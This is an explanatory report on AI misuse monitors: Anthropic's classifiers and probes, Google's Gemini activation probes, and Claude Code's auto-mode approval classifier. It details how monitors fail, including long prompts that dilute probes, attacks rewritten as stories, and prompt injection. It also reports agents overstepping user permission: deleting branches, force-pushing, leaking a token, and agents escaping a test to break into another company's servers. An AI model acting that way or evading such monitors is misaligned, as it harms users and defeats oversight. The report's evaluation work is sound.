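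Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this pattern when they combined classifiers on the 7,000 attack exchanges. Averaging the Haiku 4.5 classifier with the smaller classifier improved only modestly on the better of the two. Averaging Haiku 4.5 with the probe let far fewer attacks succeed than either did alone, and it used less compute than the pair of classifiers. The probe's ranking of the exchanges also matched Haiku's less closely than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe reads the target model's activations, whereas the two classifiers are separate models that read the text.

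The comparison may slightly overstate the combinations' performance, because the researchers chose the weights on the test data. For the probe and Haiku, however, equal weights did nearly as well. The researchers also didn't test the pair against a single classifier larger than Haiku 4.5. In earlier experiments that came closer to that comparison, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put cheap monitors in front of a classifier based on their largest model, without averaging any scores. The cascade sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Their explanation is that, with a low enough threshold, the cheap monitor removed many harmless exchanges that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

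Kramár and colleagues found a similar gain with Google's probes for Gemini. Sending 8% of cases to the language model lowered the error rate below that of either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. But averaging helped in only one of Karne's 21 pairs.

Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate the target's output more easily than its internal representations. Karne's probes missed most of the mildly worded requests that the target answered, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe differently and on a narrower subject, so it may do better. Their tests can't show whether it is harder to fool, because they used earlier attacks by people who weren't adapting to the probe.

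### False alarms on live traffic

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it. In a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, so the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives.

Anthropic describes this as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the rate in the paper is a share of all queries. Some of the 500 may have been harmful, so at most 500 were false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

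Anthropic also calls the result an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and a conversation can contain many queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of queries on live traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The single exchange classifier and the two-classifier cascade both refused fewer queries than the final system, so part of its cost saving came with slightly more refusals.

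A refusal rate also depends on which requests the developer decides to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries deliberately blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology queries by about 85%. The 0.05% therefore applies to one set of rules and one model's traffic, and a developer using the same architecture with broader rules could see far more refusals.

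### What the attacks reveal about misses

The evidence on what the system misses comes from people who tried to break it, making about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, so the attack that used this vulnerability must have gotten them for six or seven.

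One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because most attempts were steps towards an attack that worked, and anyone who finds such an attack can reuse it. The paper reports the outcome of the attacks but not how many individual harmful answers got through. An attack that succeeded on five of the eight questions would not count as high-risk, although those five answers could still help someone.

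The final system had the lowest discovery rate of the four, at 0.005 per thousand queries, but that rate is based on a single case. Its 95% confidence interval, about 0.0001 to 0.028, includes the oldest design's rate of 0.019. Conditions also differed between tests. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks more likely to succeed, which makes the low count somewhat more impressive. However, the target was now Sonnet 4.5, and its own refusals may have stopped some attacks.

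A reward programme also attracts only some kinds of attacker. None of the programme's participants found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from the company's August 2026 report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. If paid participants find no universal jailbreaks, that is therefore weak evidence that stronger attackers would fail.

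In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak against its classifiers since May 2025. It had learned of some privately, through its reward programme and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic also said it had given lower priority to offline monitoring, in which slower, more thorough classifiers check traffic afterwards, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. Offline monitoring is one of the few ways to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in real traffic, so this decision makes the miss rate harder to measure.

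Harmful requests can also bypass the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking classifiers for contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and the setting also switched off the logging.

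## Google's activation probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described how they built probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. Google has used what they learned in the probes it runs on its public Gemini products. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts about a million tokens, whereas Anthropic cut off every exchange at 20,000 when it tested its own probe. A million tokens can hold several complete code repositories, and a user can put one harmful request anywhere in them.

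Google's researchers found that a probe trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with related code from public repositories, which brought the typical length to around 900,000 tokens.

Training on long prompts cut one probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

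### How a long text hides a short request

Suppose a linear probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. (These scores are invented.) A prompt of 100 tokens, 60 of them harmful, gets

(60 × 5 + 40 × (−1)) / 100 = 2.6

and the probe flags it. With the same 60 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, the average is

(60 × 5 + 899,940 × (−1)) / 900,000 = −0.9996

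An entirely harmless prompt would get −1, so in practice no threshold can separate the two.

An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens deserve more weight. A small neural network first converts the activations at each token j into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. The probe then computes a value v_j and a weight a_j = exp(q · y_j) for the token, where q is a learned list of numbers, and takes the weighted average:

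score = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

Suppose each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens hold nearly all the weight and the score is almost 5. In the long prompt, they hold about 6% of it, because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the score is about −0.6. The attention probe in the study missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. (Kramár and colleagues write that this design flags too much on long inputs, but in their results it flagged none of the long harmless prompts.)

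Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. It has several "heads", each with its own way of computing values, and adds up the highest value that each head finds:

score = Σ_h max_j v_(h,j)

With one head, the example prompt scores 5 at either length. But a longer text also has more harmless tokens that could score high. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 100 tokens and is almost certain to cause one at 900,000. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

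The third design, the "max of rolling means" attention probe, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. For the window ending at token t,

m_t = (a_(t−9) v_(t−9) + … + a_t v_t) / (a_(t−9) + … + a_t)

and the score is the largest m_t. If all tokens have equal weight, one stray high-scoring token has little effect, as with Anthropic's 16-token window, while ten harmful tokens in a row still give 5, however long the rest of the prompt is. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out one difference: Anthropic's training blends all the windows instead of keeping only the highest.

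Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The search started from an attention probe and independently arrived at the idea of taking maxima. Its feedback included some long prompts, which the other designs trained on short prompts never received, so the resulting probes' scores on long inputs are a less strict test.

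### Where each design fails

The table compares four probes trained on short prompts with two Gemini models prompted to detect attacks. The multi-turn attacks start harmlessly and become malicious over several messages. The known jailbreaks are short attacks that the researchers modified with published tricks. For the last kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story. The "security" prompts are harmless but resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past data breach happened.

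The study gives no intervals for separate test sets. The brackets hold 95% binomial intervals for the number of cases that the published percentages imply, such as 231 long attacks and 61 security conversations. (The paper lists larger numbers for some sets, but the percentages don't fit them.)

| | Linear, averaged | Attention | Rolling means | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
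| **Misses, %** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 14 (11–17) | 10 (7–13) | 9 (6–12) | 10 (7–13) | 9 (6–12) | 16 (13–20) |
| Long attacks | 99 (97–100) | 88 (83–91) | 3 (1–6) | 5 (3–8) | 6 (4–10) | 13 (10–18) |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63 (57–69) | 36 (30–42) | 26 (21–32) | 32 (27–38) | 14 (10–18) | 21 (16–26) |
| Known jailbreaks | 70 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Attacks as stories | 48 (43–52) | 43 (39–48) | 42 (38–47) | 28 (24–32) | 21 (17–25) | 34 (30–38) |
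| **False alarms, %** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 (0.2–1.3) | 0 (0–0.5) | 1.2 (0.7–2.3) | 1.7 (1.0–2.9) | 0.7 (0.3–1.6) | 0.2 (0.1–0.9) |
| Security, short | 11 (7–18) | 10 (6–16) | 7 (4–12) | 5 (3–10) | 14 (9–21) | 7 (4–12) |
| Security, multi-turn | 8 (4–18) | 3 (1–11) | 11 (6–22) | 7 (3–16) | 20 (12–31) | 13 (7–24) |
| **Weighted total, %** | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

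The table gives no intervals for two test sets. The researchers made thousands of jailbreaks from the same few hundred attacks, so the cases aren't independent and a binomial interval would be too narrow. The paper reports about 33,000 prompts in the short ordinary set, so its margin would be about a tenth of a point.

The rolling-means probe and AlphaEvolve's design largely fix the failure on long attacks, but no design is best on every test. The rolling-means probe misses fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, but it misses about twice as many multi-turn attacks and attacks written as stories. AlphaEvolve's probe does better on the stories and worse on the jailbreaks. Flash has the highest false-alarm rates on security questions, but there were so few cases that its intervals overlap with those of most of the probes.

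A small language model that reads the text itself can also do worse on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) studies the same problem in guard models trained on short text, and one of its remedies is to split the input into chunks and check each one. The relevant passage may also fall outside the text a monitor reads. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a detector that compares a text's activations with stored examples and reads only 256 tokens. In a test where the question and answer came after a long passage, this limit cut them off in every input of more than 1,000 tokens.

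In the first section's example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, the rolling-means probe would catch 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, based on its rates for short prompts. That would be far too many for blocking users, but a second stage could handle them. The error rates also depend heavily on the threshold. When the researchers gave misses a fifth of the weight in choosing it, the probe's false alarms on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its misses rose from 9% to 17% on short attacks and from 42% to 70% on the stories.

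The ranking by weighted total is less settled than it looks. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models, but in their totals it scored 2.5%, behind both Flash and Pro. The totals also match a weight of 2 for misses, although the stated weight is 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still come first, but Pro would drop to about the same level as the rolling-means and AlphaEvolve probes.

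Small test sets also make the results less certain. The formula that Kramár and colleagues use for a language model's margin of error gives a range of about 1.7% to 2.4% for Flash's total and about 2.2% to 3.0% for the rolling-means probe's. Most of the probe's uncertainty comes from the 812 long ordinary prompts, of which it flagged ten. Training adds variation too. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they simulated repeating this process, the rolling-means probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's only 51% of the time.

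The linear probe may be weaker than other linear probes. On other datasets, the researchers' linear probes did clearly worse than standard logistic regression, which fits the same sort of classifier. The researchers blame a training setup meant for larger probes. Their probes also read a single layer, and they did not test one that reads all layers, as Anthropic's does. Better training wouldn't remove the dilution caused by averaging, but it might narrow the gaps on other inputs.

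The story attacks are the hardest for most monitors to catch, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and Gemini then gave a harmful answer. After AlphaEvolve had improved the instructions for writing the stories, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed up to 78% of the time. The attacking model did no better when it learned from its failures than when it started afresh each time.

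Changing what the target is doing when the probe reads its activations can help the probe generalize to unfamiliar inputs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message that asks the target to classify the message as malicious or benign, and places the probe at the end of that instruction. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks that were not used to train the probe. It adds little computation because the target's computation for the message itself can be reused.

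### Passing uncertain cases to Gemini

The rolling-means probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues run it before a language model in the two-threshold cascade described in the first section. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, t₀, flags those that score above an upper threshold, t₁, and sends the rest to the language model.

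To choose the thresholds, Google's researchers sort a labelled set of cases by the probe's score and start with the language model classifying all of them. They then hand cases over to the probe from both ends of the list, always choosing the end that adds less error per language model call avoided. For example, if the next 100 cases would add two errors at the low end but only one at the high end, they hand over the high-end cases first. Some steps reduce the total error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

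Kramár and colleagues claim that combining a probe with a language model can give a lower miss rate than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of cases. Their figures for the saving vary, but it looks real because they all imply a cost under a tenth of that of using Flash for everything. They report passing on 8% of prompts in one place and about 3% in another, and put the cost at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's. At an average price per call, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything, and 3% about a thirty-third.

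The researchers published only a weighted total error for the combination, which does not show whether it misses fewer attacks than Flash. With the weights that match their totals, a one-point drop in false alarms on long ordinary prompts offsets a 25-point rise in misses on one of the attack sets. The combination could therefore have a lower total error than Flash and still miss more attacks.

The lower total is itself uncertain. Its interval overlaps with Flash's, and the researchers looked for the best thresholds on the test data, which favours the combination. (They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter.) A simple calculation gives a sense of how well the probe would have to choose. If it passed on a random 8% of cases, the total error would be about

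0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

which is well above Flash's 2.04%. To beat Flash, the 8% must contain a large share of the probe's mistakes. That is plausible, since mistakes tend to have scores near the threshold, but a separate test would have to confirm it. For now, the evidence supports a total error close to Flash's at under a tenth of the price.

The rule also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the averaging probe from the earlier example were the first stage, it would score the long attack below t₀, and the rule would not send the attack to Gemini.

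### A probe that computes more for hard cases

A developer can also give uncertain cases to a larger version of the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built one that starts as an ordinary linear probe and adds up to four further terms. Its input z is the average of the target's activations over the whole prompt. Using the first n terms, the score is

P_n(z) = w₀ + w · z + Σ_(k=2..n) Σ_(r=1..64) λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · z)^k

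The part before the sums is the linear probe. The term for k = 2 computes 64 more weighted sums of the activations, squares them and adds the squares with learned weights λ. This lets the probe respond to pairs of activations that are informative only together. The next term uses cubes and can respond to groups of three, and the terms continue up to the fifth power. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe works even if it stops after an earlier term.

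An operator can fix the number of terms the probe computes or let it vary by prompt. If it varies, the probe converts its score into a probability after each term and stops once the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose it stops at 0.1 or below and at 0.9 or above. A linear score of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60, so the probe computes the squared term. If that adds 1.0 to the score, the probability rises to 0.80, so the probe computes the cubic term. If that adds 1.2, the probability rises to 0.93, and the probe flags the prompt without computing the remaining terms.

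On WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, stopping early often gave about the same F1 as computing all five terms, with slightly more computation than a linear probe. But stopping early saves so little computation in practice that a developer could compute all five terms every time. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full five-term probe has about 1.4 million. The probe runs once per prompt because its input is already averaged, and even the full probe needs only about a twenty-thousandth of the computation that Gemma spends on a single token.

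The full version is also only modestly more accurate than the linear probe. Its F1 on the test set was 0.04 to 1.35 points higher across four target models. The extra terms helped more with some kinds of harm, raising accuracy by almost ten points on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes. Oldfield and colleagues note that adding terms often doesn't improve results steadily.

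Oldfield and colleagues also compared their probes on Gemma with larger monitors. On WildGuardMix, the full probe had an F1 of 88.5 and the linear probe 86.9, while GPT-4o-mini had 86.6, Claude 3 Haiku 83.2 and Llama Guard 3 76.9. They call this comparison preliminary. The probes were trained on other prompts from WildGuardMix and so had learned its definition of harm, whereas the language models had no training on it and used an instruction that nobody had carefully optimised. On ToxicChat, which defines harm differently, the full probe flagged 8% of harmless prompts and had a precision of 44%, while the linear probe flagged 12.5% and had a precision of 33%.

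Oldfield and colleagues did not test the long inputs on which Google's averaging probes failed. Their probe also averages over the whole prompt, so its later polynomial terms can't recover a short harmful passage that the average has diluted. They suggest that a language model could serve as a last stage. It would read the original text, but only for prompts that the probe could not classify confidently.

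## The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code

Anthropic also runs a two-stage monitor on the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer's permission before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic worries that people who keep approving requests stop paying attention to them. Some developers avoid the requests by turning off all the checks.

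In auto mode, a language model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the developer's place. Anthropic tuned it to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. In past incidents at Anthropic, the agent deleted shared branches (separate lines of work on the same code) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

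### Which actions the classifier checks

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because developers can review them with version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

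Developers can write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode keeps the narrow rules but suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because these would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for example by claiming the user had agreed to it. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at spotting overeager actions when it saw all this text. It had the fewest misses when it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

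Removing so much text also removes evidence the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

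### One token, then reasoning

The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model that a developer could also choose for the agent. Its savings therefore come mainly from writing fewer tokens. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first answers "yes" or "no" in a single token. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same text again with a different final instruction and reasons before it decides.

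Suppose the reasoning takes 300 tokens (an invented figure) and the filter flags 8.5% of actions. The average number of tokens written per action is then

1 + 0.085 × 300 = 26.5

which is about eleven times fewer than if the model reasoned about every action. The filter still has to read the conversation each time, but the reasoning stage can reuse most of that computation.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first column of the table covers real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second covers real overeager actions that employees had refused or that were discovered afterwards. The last covers generated attempts, many of them disguised, to send private data to outsiders.

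| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000) | Misses, overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5, or about 95%, of the filter's false alarms. It also clears some actions that the filter was right to flag. The filter passes on 93.4% of the overeager actions and the two stages together block 83%, so the reasoning stage clears

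1 − 83 / 93.4 = 11%

of the dangerous actions it receives. By the same calculation, it clears about 4% of the synthetic data theft. On overeager actions, it accounts for 10.4 of the 17 points of misses, or about three-fifths.

If a million actions include 100 dangerous ones, as in the first section's example, the filter alone would catch about 93 of them and raise 85,000 false alarms. With both stages, the classifier would catch 83 and raise 4,000 false alarms. The reasoning stage prevents about 7,800 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it misses.

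That may be a good trade in this role, even though a false alarm does not end the session. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns of the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The developer has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, it would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, so the developer would often have to step in during a long session. At 0.4%, reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000.

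The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the filter, which may make the 6.6% better than it would be on new cases. (The 6.6% is probably an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number.) The set contains only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those that nobody noticed.

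Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 actions used to calculate the false-alarm rate include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the rate is higher among the commands the classifier checks.

### Approval for something else

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, the user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of changes to shared code. The agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history of those changes, although the user had not agreed to that. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one.

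Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That fits the results of *AutoMonitor-Bench*, where prompt changes mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where it is easy to misjudge what the user has permitted. In one task, a user wants to cancel a stale job on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

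Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it edited the list instead. In most real projects, such an edit would not cancel anything, so the 81% may overstate the danger. But some project folders contain files that control live systems, and the exemption is a serious gap in those projects.

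The classifier did check the other 91 unauthorised actions, but it blocked only 27 of them, or 30%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it checked, or 32%, so it did no better than blocking at random. A language model labelled the actions, and it agreed with a human check on 44 of 50, so some labels are probably wrong. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Still, both their test and Anthropic's own examples show that the classifier is poor at working out how far a user's permission extends.

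Some commands do harm that can't be seen in their text or in the user's request. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but each project's files define what the command does, and it could delete the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *TRACE*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file. They ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results don't measure the accuracy of Anthropic's model.

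Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the same model what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of harmless versions of the tasks that were blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. The agent and the approving model stayed the same, so the improvement came from better information.

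In a separate test, Wu and colleagues compared this with giving the approving model more of the conversation. With the full conversation instead of the command alone, harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but false alarms on the harmless versions rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. With both the conversation and the command's effects, false alarms fell to 1.0%.

Running commands in advance added only about half a second per allowed command. But a system can't take back data that has already left the computer, so Caper has to cut off network access during the trial run. A malicious tool could also detect that it is in a trial and wait.

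### How 1,053 people did on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

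Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If Anthropic had used the testers as a second check on everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

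The testers added little mainly because they caught so little. Even if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of its 116 misses, for a combined figure of 90.5%. The result therefore doesn't show how much a careful second reader would add.

Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' performance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Real users also appear to pay more attention to requests they see less often. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions.

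The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than developers usually do. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made the classifier's task easier than judging whether a user had agreed to something. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 sessions are weaker evidence about the classifier than they appear to be. Anthropic also gives no figure for harmless commands blocked in the study, so the comparison covers only dangerous commands that were missed.

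Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

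### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mostly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo tested the classifier again, the miss rate across all the attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

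Some of those attacks were ones that Anthropic had seen. Apollo also kept a separate set that the company never had access to, and there the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic does not report whether false alarms rose as well. It also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do without prompting.

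Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file for the agent to find. Anthropic commissioned the test, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

We can learn very little about the classifier from this result, because attacks on the same models with no checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, about two of the 2,160 succeeded, so auto mode could hardly have prevented more than two. Auto mode also includes a separate probe that looks for planted instructions and warns the agent, and the probe, rather than the classifier, might have stopped even those two. The attackers also developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and might have succeeded more often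 if they had adapted them to the newer models.

The monitor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had many more attacks to stop. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (137 of 720). Codex's automatic reviewer cut this by more than two-thirds, to 5.83% (42 of 720). Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned that coding agents are vulnerable to such attacks, welcomed the zero on his blog but wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

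### What has changed since March

The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, though Anthropic can change the model from its own servers. The classifier now also reads the project's file of standing instructions to Claude. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. This is a small step toward Caper, which shows the approving model what a command will do.

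Anthropic has also added many rules to the classifier, such as ones that now block the agent from disabling tests that guard security features and from approving its own changes to shared code. Another rule stops the agent from deleting a folder whose name came only from the output of an earlier command, because the classifier never receives that output and can't check what the agent would delete. The classifier should never approve some data leaks, even if the user asks.

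A safeguard for unattended sessions has weakened since March, when repeated blocks ended a session if nobody was available to ask. According to the current documentation, a blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can try something else.

The figures in Anthropic's original table therefore describe an older model with fewer rules. The August article gives no new false-alarm rate and no new miss rate for the 52 overeager actions. It says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the original false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Without knowing how many of the blocks were correct, readers can't tell whether they prevented harm.

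### Choosing the comparison

In March, Anthropic wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Blocking 83% of overeager actions was a clear improvement for developers who had turned off all checks, but auto mode was arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic said auto mode was meant for the first group, and for tasks where careful review was not worth the effort.

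In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. A later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the default for all sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Developers can still choose manual mode, but those who never think about the setting get auto mode, even if they would have reviewed actions carefully.

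Anthropic's argument for the change depends on how people usually review commands. If developers are as inattentive as the testers, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands get through in manual mode and 11 in auto mode. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so the agent may attempt more dangerous commands. It would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through as in manual mode, or about five times as many if auto mode missed 17% of them, its miss rate for real overeager actions.

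A careful developer who catches 95% of dangerous commands, however, lets only five in 100 through, and switching to auto mode would more than double that number. They would also lose the chance to stop harmful edits to project files, because auto mode allows those edits without a check. Nobody has measured how many developers review this carefully or what share of dangerous commands they catch.

Anthropic published nearly all the evidence in favour of auto mode and paid for the main comparisons. It also published the unfavourable 17% figure, which it called "the honest number". The independent tests used tasks designed to make approval systems fail, so they can't show how well the classifier performs on ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that developers review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

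## OpenAI's four-layer monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents mostly happens after they act, whereas Claude Code's classifier decides whether to allow an action before it runs. OpenAI's agents keep working while a series of monitors reviews what they have done, and people step in if something looks dangerous. OpenAI described the system on 29 October 2026, about three months after some of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's servers. The monitors look for misalignment, meaning behaviour the company did not intend, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating an evaluation.

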